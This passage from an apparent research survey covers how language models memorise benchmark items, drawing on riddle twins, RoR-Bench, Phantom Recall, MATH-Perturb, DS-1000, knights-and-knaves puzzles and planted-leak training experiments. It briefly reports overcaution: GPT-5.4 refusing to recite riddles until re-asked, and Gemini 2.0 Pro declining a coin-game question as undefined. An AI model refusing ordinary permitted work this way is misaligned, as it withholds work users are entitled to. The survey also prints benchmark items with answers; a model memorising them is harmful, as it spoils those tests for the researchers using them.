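|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
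| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The researchers report the link between recall and accuracy as odds ratios, where the odds of a right answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. When a model's recall score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high (95% interval 1.10 to 1.84), but its odds of solving the twin were 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). For questions that a model would otherwise get right half the time, accuracy would be 59% on the riddle and 43% on the twin.

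These opposite effects are stronger evidence of memory than the drop in accuracy. A badly worded twin or a general habit of expecting tricks would lower the score whether or not the model could recite the riddle. If recall were just a sign of a more capable model, it should go with higher accuracy on both versions. Memory of the particular riddle explains why recall helps where the old answer is right and hurts where it is wrong.

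The evidence is still a correlation over 30 riddles, and memorizing a riddle doesn't force a model to repeat its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the twins, while Claude solved 34.6%. Among the other eight models, the three that recalled the fewest riddles did best on the twins. But Qwen3.5 scored 23 points lower on the twins than on the riddles, even though it recited only one riddle nearly word for word. It may have answered as if the twins contained a trick, or it may have memorized the riddles in different wording, since it produced close paraphrases of many of them.

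Completion tests of this kind are therefore better at showing that a model has seen a text than that it hasn't. A model that reproduces a distinctive ending has almost certainly seen the text, but one that doesn't may still know the answer, or may decline to recite. GPT-5.4 refused on four riddles, and the researchers asked again until it complied. The test also measures memory of the question, not of the answer. Riddles and their answers usually circulate together, but in other material memory of the two can differ, as it did in Ovcharov's memory test on examination questions.

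### Weak points in the riddle set

The study reports that no model used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept exceeding the time limit. The models might have done better with extended reasoning, and stronger models have come out since.

The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answer to each question, but found that other answers sometimes made sense too, so their main results accept valid alternatives. An answer recalled from the original riddle can therefore count as correct on its twin. A cowboy who arrives on a horse called Sunday can still leave on a Monday, and the scoring allows this. In another riddle, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and he saves himself by saying that he will be hanged. In the twin, telling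 the truth sets him free, but the old answer still works and is counted as correct. The gap between riddles and twins remained when only the intended answers were accepted.

The labels are also imperfect. The answer key labels the standard answers to five of the 30 genuine riddles as literal, so not every original has a trick to remove. Some twins are far from minimal. For example, one riddle describes a map, which has cities but no houses and forests but no trees, and its twin reverses every clause to describe the Earth.

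The average of 50.7% is a poor guide to any particular model, because there are only 30 pairs and the models differ so much. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average would be about 46%. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly every original right, so its accuracies on the original and altered riddles are enough to place its pair accuracy between about 32% and 35%.

### Drifting boats and hungry lions

Models failed in similar ways on two earlier collections of puzzles that need some calculation or logic. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly from blogs and children's exercises, and changed a condition in each so that it needed a different method. They could not change only the numbers, because the researchers thought models could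 already cope with that.

In one problem, a boat that moves at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for eight hours with a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and comes back at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream instead of sailing, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return takes two hours. When Yan and colleagues tried English versions of the two problems on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it answered 12 hours to both and gave the same calculation.

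The table shows scores on the text problems, averaged over five attempts. The last two columns give the scores when the prompt included a warning that the question contains no mistakes.

| Model | Originals | Twins | Originals, with warning | Twins, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
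| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

The average score across all the models was 52 points lower on the twins. Recitation was even clearer on the image problems, many of which use famous optical illusions. Most of these questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on the originals but only 14.7% on the twins, which means it usually gave the original answer. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often identified the image as a particular illusion. Claude models rarely did so, and they scored lower on the originals but higher on the twins.

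Not every twin in RoR-Bench is convincing. In one original, a police officer runs at 5 m/s after a thief who is 100 metres ahead and runs at 3 m/s, so the officer catches up in 50 seconds. In the twin, the thief hasn't noticed the officer, and the answer key gives 20 seconds, which assumes the thief is standing still, though he could be running without knowing that anyone is behind him. Another 32 of the text twins have no solution, and none of the nine main models recognised this more than 15% of the time. As with "none of the above" options, part of the problem may be a general tendency not to conclude that a question has no answer.

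For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 edited versions of 25 well-known puzzles by hand. The title is their term for a model confidently repeating a remembered solution that no longer fits. Models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the edited ones, o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%.

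One edited riddle offers a condemned man a room full of fire, a room of shooters, or a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions have gone three years without food, so they are dead. A model given the edited version chose the lions and explained that they would probably be dead after three days. All three rooms are deadly, so the best choice is debatable, but the explanation evidently comes from the original. Fascendini and colleagues used the same riddle but made one room empty, which gives their version a clear answer.

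Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also examined the reasoning of five small open models step by step. Roughly half of the steps were sound. Another 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion, from either a correct or a wrong premise. The most common fault in a premise was insufficient evidence (24–27%), followed by an unsupported assumption (21–23%). GPT-4o assigned most of these labels and agreed with human annotators 71% of the time. The labels show where an argument broke down, but not whether the model was following a remembered solution, so they can't show how many of the errors were phantom recall. The inventive answers in *The Riddle Riddle* are a closer measure of phantom recall.

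### Results with extended reasoning

Results from the two collections seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. On the RoR-Bench twins, turning reasoning on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 26.8 to 25.1 and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 21.4 to 23.8. On the Phantom Recall puzzles, reasoning models scored 8 to 30 points higher. The gap was largest between o3 and GPT-4o, with o3 solving 48 edited puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missing only three that GPT-4o solved.

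The RoR-Bench comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because it tests the same model with reasoning on and off. GPT-4o and o3 differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the whole 30-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning. But the RoR-Bench models date from early 2025, and later models may use reasoning more effectively.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, found that reasoning models also fail on famous puzzles made trivial by small edits. It used 97 of these altered puzzles, which it called "unpuzzles". In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and a fairly subtle proof shows that they can't. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons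 instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models including o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did well on the originals and poorly on the unpuzzles, often reusing steps from the harder solution.

### Whether the model is correcting a typing error

These failures may come from correcting an apparent mistake in the question. A model that has learned the boat problem may treat "drifts" as an error for "sails" and answer the corrected question, as people often do. If so, the model has read the twin correctly but misjudged the user's intention.

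Some replies fit this reading well. In one Phantom Recall puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the model must give the probability that two collide. The ants all go the same way, so the answer is zero. One model wrote that it would interpret the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the usual answer of 3/4. It is reasonable to suspect a mistake in the question, since a random pick needs more than one option.

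Yan and colleagues tested the objection by telling models, in the warning shown in the table, that the questions were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. Scores on the twins rose by about five points on average and by 11 for o1, which still left most of the gap. On a subset of text problems that didn't need a model to judge the answers, the warning changed the scores of six models by between −2.6 and +4.4 points. The test is imperfect because the warning may also make a model read more carefully, and a model may still treat the question as mistaken. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 81.9 to 44.4, partly because the model became too strict. For example, it declined to answer whether a coin game was fair because the question didn't define "fair".

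Examples helped somewhat more. Nine leading models gained 12.5 points on average when the prompt included both the warning and the original problem with its solution. They gained 10.3 points when the prompt instead included five other twins with their answers and no warning. These examples should have made it obvious that the unusual wording was intentional, yet no model reached 50%.

The researchers also checked how GPT-4o had scored o1's answers. They found 12 cases in which o1 had partly noticed the changed condition but assumed something else. o1 got about 70% of the 158 twins wrong, so these cases make up roughly one in nine of its errors. The true share may be higher, because a model can correct a supposed mistake without mentioning it. Reasoning models were more likely to notice the change and then treat the problem as normal, while other models often showed no sign of noticing. The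 typing-error explanation is therefore more plausible for reasoning models.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also rewrote 43 of their more open-ended edits to narrow the possible answers. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. In the open version, the model has to explain how, and the familiar answer is that the river is frozen. In the rewritten version, it has to choose whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald, so it must compare the familiar answer directly with one that fits the hot weather. However, the annotators tried out the wording on the models under test, so these items may partly reflect how those models tend to answer.

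Malek and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting 64 of their unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. Nobody would mistake this for a misprint of the chameleon puzzle. Every model did better on the new versions than on the unpuzzles, so the models could handle the easy logic and the familiar setting was causing errors. This is strong evidence against the difficulty objection, but it doesn't show whether the models were reciting an answer or correcting a supposed typing error, since both depend on recognising the original.

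### Recognising a type of puzzle

A model can also misapply a known solution to a puzzle it has never seen. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue in *Beyond Memorization* that rote recall is the extreme case of a broader strategy they call pattern-based reasoning, in which the model identifies a problem as a familiar type and applies the solution for that type. The model is reciting in the narrow sense only if it has seen the same problem before. Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguished having seen the test items from having practised thousands of similar ones.

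The experiment uses puzzles about what people know. In the simplest version, two children can each see the other's forehead but not their own, and only one forehead is muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy. The muddy child sees a clean forehead, so she knows she is the muddy one and says so. The other child can then work out that he is clean, because if he were muddy too, she couldn't have been sure.

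Gabay and colleagues generated 1,400 puzzles of this kind, each with ten characters. The puzzles used three classic stories, including the muddy children, and four new ones, such as one about gymnasts who know everyone's results but their own. In half the puzzles, each character saw all the others, as usual. In the other half, each character saw a random selection of them, so the standard formula did not work.

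With the usual arrangement, most of the models in the main analysis did as well on the new stories as on the classic ones, which memory of a particular text can't explain. Accuracy fell sharply when the characters saw only some of the others, and Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly been applying a known pattern. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model that reasons would also succeed on the new stories. The altered arrangement is also harder, since the solver must keep track of many possible situations. Unlike the riddle twins, these puzzles have no human scores to show how much harder they became.

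Comparing different stories within the harder puzzles avoids this problem, because the logic stays the same. GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classic ones, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did the opposite. As with the football fans, a familiar story seems to have led GPT-5 to a solution that no longer applied. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both kinds of story, so the harder logic was probably its main difficulty.

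## Mathematics, logic and code problems edited to change the solution

Gabay and colleagues made their forehead puzzles harder when they edited them. This can happen with any problem that takes several steps to solve, because an edit that changes the solution may also change the difficulty. The main studies of mathematics, logic and code report no human scores like those for the riddles, so they need other ways to tell whether a model is repeating a remembered solution or can't solve the new problem.

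### Simple and hard edits to competition problems

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 problems from MATH, a benchmark based on American high-school competitions. They used only problems from the highest of its five difficulty levels, because the best models already solved more than 90% of the whole benchmark. They made two versions of each problem. In the "simple" version, the original method still works but leads to a different answer. In the "hard" version, the original method fails, although the wording is still close to the original. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a second annotator checked each answer.

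In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. A simple edit, in the paper's sense, would be to seat 12 people instead of ten. The same method then gives 12 groups out of 220, or 3/55.

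In the published hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. It is no longer enough for the three to be neighbours, because the second presenter must also sit in the middle. One in three orders meets this condition, so the answer is 1/36.

The table gives the accuracy of six of the 18 models, in per cent. None of them were allowed to run code, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

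| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

These models' scores fell by between zero and six percentage points on the simple edits, and by between 14 and 28 on the hard edits. The paper's abstract reports drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but these are drops from the simple edits to the hard ones, so they exclude any loss caused merely by changing the answer.

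Huang and colleagues took problems from both the public training set and the public test set of MATH, which gives a partial check on memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the training-set problems in their original form but only 7.3% after simple edits. On the test-set problems, its accuracy was 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. The model had evidently memorised many training problems without learning to solve similar ones.

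The hard edits show no such pattern in the stronger models. Six of the nine commercial models lost more accuracy on problems from the test set than on problems from the training set. If memory of particular training problems had caused most of the drop, the opposite result would be more likely. But the comparison is weak, because the models may have trained on the test set too.

### Using a method that no longer fits

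Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the hard version of the round-table problem. It listed both seating conditions correctly, concluded that all three people must sit consecutively, and then solved the original problem. Huang and colleagues describe this as a new form of memorisation, in which a model applies a learned technique without checking that it still fits.

The error takes a different form in a second example. The original problem asks for all integers *n* that satisfy an equation with rounded-down fractions, and the only solution is 5. The hard edit changes the fractions and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. In some attempts, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, but gave both as its answer, as if the question still asked for all solutions.

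Neither error happened every time. In 20 attempts, Claude solved the round-table problem half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of the kind described above. o1-mini solved its problem in 75% of attempts, and all its mistakes were of the kind described.

To estimate how common these errors are, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorisation. These samples are too small to show that the models' rates differ.

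On the hard edits, nine of o1-mini's 60 errors were original-answer errors, compared with 14 of GPT-4o's 169. These errors make up a larger share of o1-mini's total mainly because it made fewer errors of other kinds. All 18 models, strong and weak, made between five and 18 original-answer errors.

This count misses many cases of a misapplied method, because a model that uses the old technique on new numbers usually gets a new wrong answer. For example, o1-mini's answer of "10 and 13" doesn't count as an original-answer error, because the original answer was 5.

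Reading the solutions catches more of these cases, but it can't show where the mistake came from. Someone who had never seen the original round-table problem could also forget that the second presenter has to sit in the middle. Researchers would need control pairs to attribute the error to memory.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On simple edits, Claude's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2%, as expected, since the original solution method still works. On hard edits, Claude's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.5%, while o1-mini's stayed at 78.5%. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed, but failed 24 it had previously solved.

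Some of the new failures that the paper attributes to the misleading example were probably due to chance, since both models gave different answers when they attempted the same problem repeatedly. Running the test twice without the example would have shown how many answers change by chance.

### How much of the drop is difficulty

Annotators deliberately made the hard edits more difficult than the original problems, following instructions to write problems that need "harder problem-solving skills". They often raised the degree of a polynomial, replaced a small number with one too large for trial and error, or removed a symmetry that had made the original easy. The drop in accuracy on hard edits therefore combines the effect of greater difficulty with any effect of memory, and accuracy alone can't separate the two. On the simple edits, which change the answer but keep the method the same, the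 stronger models lose little accuracy.

Other studies also found that added difficulty lowers scores. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested models on edited school mathematics problems in Bangla. The top models scored above 85% when an edit only replaced numbers, but most models scored below 80% when an edit added an operation. *RIDE* (2025) used item response theory, a statistical method for estimating question difficulty, to rewrite competition problems into harder ones. Models lost an average of 21.7% of their original accuracy. Even GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, which are newer than any model in *MATH-Perturb*, lost some. Relative drops like this can look large when the starting score is low. For example, one small model fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on one benchmark, a relative drop of 80%.

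*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that *MATH-Perturb* has only two strengths of edit. A longer series of increasingly difficult edits could show whether accuracy declines gradually or falls suddenly where the old method stops working. A sudden fall would be better evidence that models keep using the old method when it no longer works.

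### Code problems with difficulty as a separate category

In an earlier study of code, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) separated edits that change the solution from edits that make the problem harder. Their benchmark, *DS-1000*, contains 1,000 data science problems built from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. They suspected that models had memorised popular solutions, so they first ran a small test on numpy-100, a set of exercises for a Python library that handles arrays of numbers. Copies of these exercises and their solutions appear thousands of times on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

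They chose 20 of the exercises and gave each one to Codex-002, an OpenAI code model, ten times. It solved 72.5% of the originals. When they reworded the problem or changed the surrounding code without changing the solution, its accuracy was 50.8%. When they changed the solution, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum, accuracy fell to 23.6%. The model still gave the original solution in 36% of cases. If that means 36% of all attempts, these answers make up almost half of its errors.

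One of their pairs shows that even an original-answer error can be ambiguous. The original problem is to give the position of the 100th element in an array, and the correct code contains 99 because Python counts from zero. The twin uses the 99th element instead, so the correct code contains 98. A model could wrongly write 99 for the twin either by repeating the old solution or by copying the number from the new question without subtracting one.

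Lai and colleagues then made the same kinds of edit to the Stack Overflow problems and added a third kind, meant to make the problems harder. The table gives Codex-002's accuracy on the edited problems and their originals.

| Type of edit | Originals | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solution, different surface | 53.2% | 49.8% | 3.4 points |
| Different solution, similar difficulty | 47.2% | 38.2% | 9.0 points |
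| Deliberately harder | 46.8% | 21.0% | 25.8 points |

Changing the solution lowered scores more than changing the surface did, and adding difficulty caused a further drop almost three times as large. A researcher who grouped the problems with changed solutions together with the harder ones would greatly overestimate the effect of memory.

Changing the solution lowered accuracy by 49 points on numpy-100 but by only nine on the Stack Overflow problems. If these edits tended to make problems much harder, accuracy should have dropped sharply on both sets. Lai and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised fewer of the Stack Overflow solutions because those appear less often online. This is reasonable, although the two sets contain different kinds of problem and the numpy-100 result comes from only 20 exercises.

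Their claim that difficulty stayed the same rests on their own judgement as experienced programmers. They did check that a solution to the original problem would fail the automatic tests for the edited one. This prevents recited answers from being counted as correct, which sometimes happened with the riddles.

### Twins made by software

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used a program to generate both the puzzles and their edited versions, so that they did not have to rely on human judgement. In these puzzles, each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each inhabitant makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which.

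They set three requirements for an edit:

- It is local, so the new puzzle looks much like the old one.
- The same principle still solves the puzzle, and the difficulty stays roughly the same.
- The new puzzle has exactly one solution, which differs from the original solution.

In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning that the two are the same type. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two differ and Oliver is a knight. Oliver is a knight in both cases, so his statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

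The program changes one word, so Oliver now says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight." Jacob's statement still shows that Oliver is a knight, and Oliver's statement now shows that Jacob is one too. The reasoning takes the same steps as before, so the two versions are much closer in difficulty than those in the round-table pair.

The program can make such edits because it stores each statement as a logical formula. Let *B*ᵢ be true if person *i* is a knight, and let *S*ᵢ be that person's statement. A solution for *N* people must make the following formula true:

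(*B*₁ ⇔ *S*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ ⇔ *S*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*B*_N ⇔ *S*_N)

Each bracket requires a person to be a knight exactly when their statement is true. The program replaces one small part of a statement or the whole statement, then checks every combination of knights and knaves. If the edited puzzle doesn't have exactly one solution, or has the same solution as before, the program tries another edit, up to 2,000 times. Changing one small part produced a valid twin for 76% of the puzzles with two people and all of the puzzles with seven or eight.

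The number of people and the maximum complexity of a statement stay the same, but the program doesn't measure how hard each new puzzle is, so some twins will be harder than their originals and others easier. Since the same generator produced the original statements, there is no obvious reason for the twins to be harder on average.

### The memorisation score

Xie and colleagues combine accuracy on the original puzzles with consistency under edits. Let Acc be the share of originals the model solves, and let CR, the consistency ratio, be the share of those that it still solves after the edit. The memorisation score is

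LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 originals and also solves the twins of 50 of those 90. Then CR is 50/90, or about 0.56, and the score is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40. With one twin per puzzle, the score equals accuracy on the originals minus pair accuracy, here 90% minus 50%. The quantity 1 − CR is the same as the forward flip rate that Tighidet and colleagues used for passages with fictitious facts.

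A model can score low because it reasons well or because it solves very few problems. For example, a model that solves ten originals and two of their twins scores 0.08, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

Like the forward flip rate, the score can be above zero simply because a model is unreliable. If a model solves each puzzle with probability *A*, and its errors on originals and twins are independent, its expected score is *A*(1 − *A*), which is at most 0.25.

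The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, well above what independent errors would produce. Scores were generally lower on new puzzles that the program generated by the same rules. These new puzzles and their twins serve as control pairs, so the difference is strong evidence that the models memorised some of the training puzzles.

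Edits to the logic produced higher memorisation scores than most changes of wording, such as unusual names or reordered statements. The exception among the wording changes was swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models expected knights to be truthful. Every training puzzle would also have taught them this, so the high score need not reflect memory of particular puzzles.

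### Memorising and learning at the same time

The trained models also became better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. A random guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model can't have memorised them all.

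As training continued, Llama's memorisation score rose, even though it failed the edited twins of a smaller share of the puzzles it solved. Both can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy on the original puzzles. For example, a model might first solve 40% of its training puzzles and fail the twins of 80% of those, for a score of 0.32. Later it might solve all of them and fail the twins of half, for a score of 0.50. It would then have memorised more puzzles, but it would also be more likely to solve the twin of a puzzle it gets right.

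Another experiment supports the conclusion that the models learned more than a list of answers. The researchers trained Llama only on wrong answers, each with at least one person's role reversed. Its accuracy on new puzzles still improved, perhaps because many of the individual roles were correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its training answers were wrong, but it could improve when no more than half were.

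Finding that a model has memorised a test doesn't show that it lacks the ability the test measures, because it may have gained some of that ability from the same training. To find out how much it has, researchers need to look at its accuracy on new puzzles as well as the gap in accuracy between originals and twins.

### Two edits to the same school problem

A model that has learned a method may still answer a particular problem from memory. To distinguish recall from calculation, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied both a number change and a paraphrase to each problem. The study tested three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages.

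For each model and language, the researchers kept only the problems that the model got right in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning. They then made two versions of each:

1. A program raised one number in the problem, usually by one or two. The researchers measured how often the model still gave the original answer in at least one of ten attempts.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased the problem and kept all its numbers. The researchers measured how often the model gave the correct answer in at least one of ten attempts.

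The table gives results for the largest model in five of the languages, in per cent.

| Language | Original answer after number change, without reasoning | With reasoning | Right answer to paraphrase, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |
| Chinese | 28 | 19 | 91 | 96 |
| Japanese | 47 | 26 | 85 | 98 |
| Swahili | 37 | 22 | 83 | 92 |
| Telugu | 33 | 18 | 76 | 78 |

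The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recalculated. The figures show that the models didn't recall every answer, and they gave the original answer less often when they could write out their reasoning. But the numbers were changed automatically, and the researchers didn't score the models' answers to the new problems, so a model that gave a different wrong answer would look the same as one that had calculated correctly. The knights and knaves program avoids this problem because it solves every twin.

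The rates of original answers probably also overstate recall. Gemini gave the same answer to the edited problem as to the original about 10% of the time, and the researchers treat these as edits that did not change the answer. Among the Japanese problems that the largest model had solved, the figure was 15%, which may partly explain the high rate there. A small change to one number can also leave the new answer close to the old one, so a model that makes a calculation error may give the old answer in one of its ten attempts.

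Changing a number by one or two usually keeps the solution steps the same, which limits differences in difficulty between the original and edited problems. Some differences may remain, since a division that came out even may now leave a remainder. Some edited stories may also no longer make sense. Gemini's different answers don't show that every edited problem was sound, because there was no answer key to compare them with.

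The choice of problems also affects the results for paraphrases. If a model solves a problem by luck in one of ten attempts, it may fail the paraphrase for the same reason it failed the other nine. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) considers only problems that a model solves every time. It labels a problem "robust" for that model if no type of edit lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and "spurious" if at least one type lowers it by 25 or more.

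Most of its edits keep the answer the same, but one adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that there is no solution. That edit creates a different kind of problem, and a model that always solved the original may fail because it rarely concludes that a question has no answer. Many models failed this way on the unsolvable puzzles in RoR-Bench.

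## Models deliberately trained on test items: WinoGrande twins and redrawn images

People who audit a released model rarely know which test items it has seen, so they have to infer memorisation from its errors. In a planted leak, researchers deliberately put test items into a model's training data and check whether a detection method finds the leak. Because they already know the model was trained on those items, they can count the leaks that the method misses. If they also keep a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the items, they can count false alarms.

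Cao and colleagues deliberately leaked test items by training LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU questions, and Xie and colleagues did the same with knights and knaves puzzles. Others have tested deliberate leaks with reworded items. Two larger experiments instead used twins of published items. One leaked sentences to language models during pretraining, and the other leaked pictures and questions to vision-language models that had already been trained.

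### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the word "it" refers to the suitcase. If the last word is "large" instead, "it" refers to the trophy. Two sentences like these form a Winograd schema. Each schema has two noun phrases, an ambiguous pronoun and a "special" word that changes what the pronoun refers to when it is replaced. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who argued that interpreting language takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Good schemas are hard to write, and according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the original collection has only 285 examples.

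*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a much larger collection of about 44,000 sentences, which crowd workers wrote in pairs. A blank replaces the pronoun, and the model has to choose which of two names fits. People get 94% right. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), the team then filtered the sentences by turning each one into a list of numbers with RoBERTa, training many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and repeatedly removing sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right.

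The filter kept 12,282 sentences but sometimes removed only one member of a pair, so about a third of the remaining sentences have no twin. Similar filtering would damage Minimal Video Pairs in the same way. The answers to the official test sentences are secret, so researchers usually report scores on a validation set of 1,267 sentences. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

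### Leaking one sentence from each pair

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in matched pairs. The "standard" model in each pair learned from ordinary English web text. The "perturbed" model learned from the same text plus additions such as book passages, invented biographies and test items. The main set has eight models, with one or eight billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word).

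The researchers randomly assigned each test item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Items with zero copies serve as the control group. Because the assignment was random, leaked and unleaked items should be equally difficult on average. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers dropped any test item that already appeared word for word in the web text. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and the perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general tests.

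For WinoGrande, the team leaked only one sentence from each pair into the training data, usually with the correct option in the blank. If they had used the trophy example, the training text would have read "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too small." To test a model, they put each option in the blank and counted the more probable sentence as the model's answer.

The models did better on a sentence the more often it had appeared in training. But they did worse on the twins of leaked sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. If they had merely learned nothing useful from the leaked sentences, they would have done equally well on the twins and the unseen pairs, so memorization must have led them to wrong answers. A model trained many times on "because the suitcase is too" will tend to assign those words a high probability even when the sentence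 ends in "large".

Counting original-answer errors adds nothing when there are only two names to choose from. The evidence comes from the randomly chosen unseen sentences, because they play the same role as control pairs.

### Repetition and format

A single copy among 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on three of the leaked benchmarks: the factual question test PopQA, the physical reasoning test PIQA, and HellaSwag. With the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker when the training set was five times as large. It was stronger in the larger models. When the researchers confined the leaks to the first quarter of training, a one-billion-parameter model no longer showed memorisation of them by the end. Leaks in the last quarter had the strongest effect.

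A follow-up study, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), measured how much leaked test items inflate a score. It used the largest Hubble models and simulated tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. With 64 or 256 copies of each leaked item, the score rose by roughly 4.6 percentage points on WinoGrande, 13.1 on MMLU and 24.0 on PopQA. Since the whole increase comes from the leaked items, accuracy on those items must have risen by about 15, 44 and 80 points. WinoGrande leaves the least room for inflation because a model that guesses is already right half the time.

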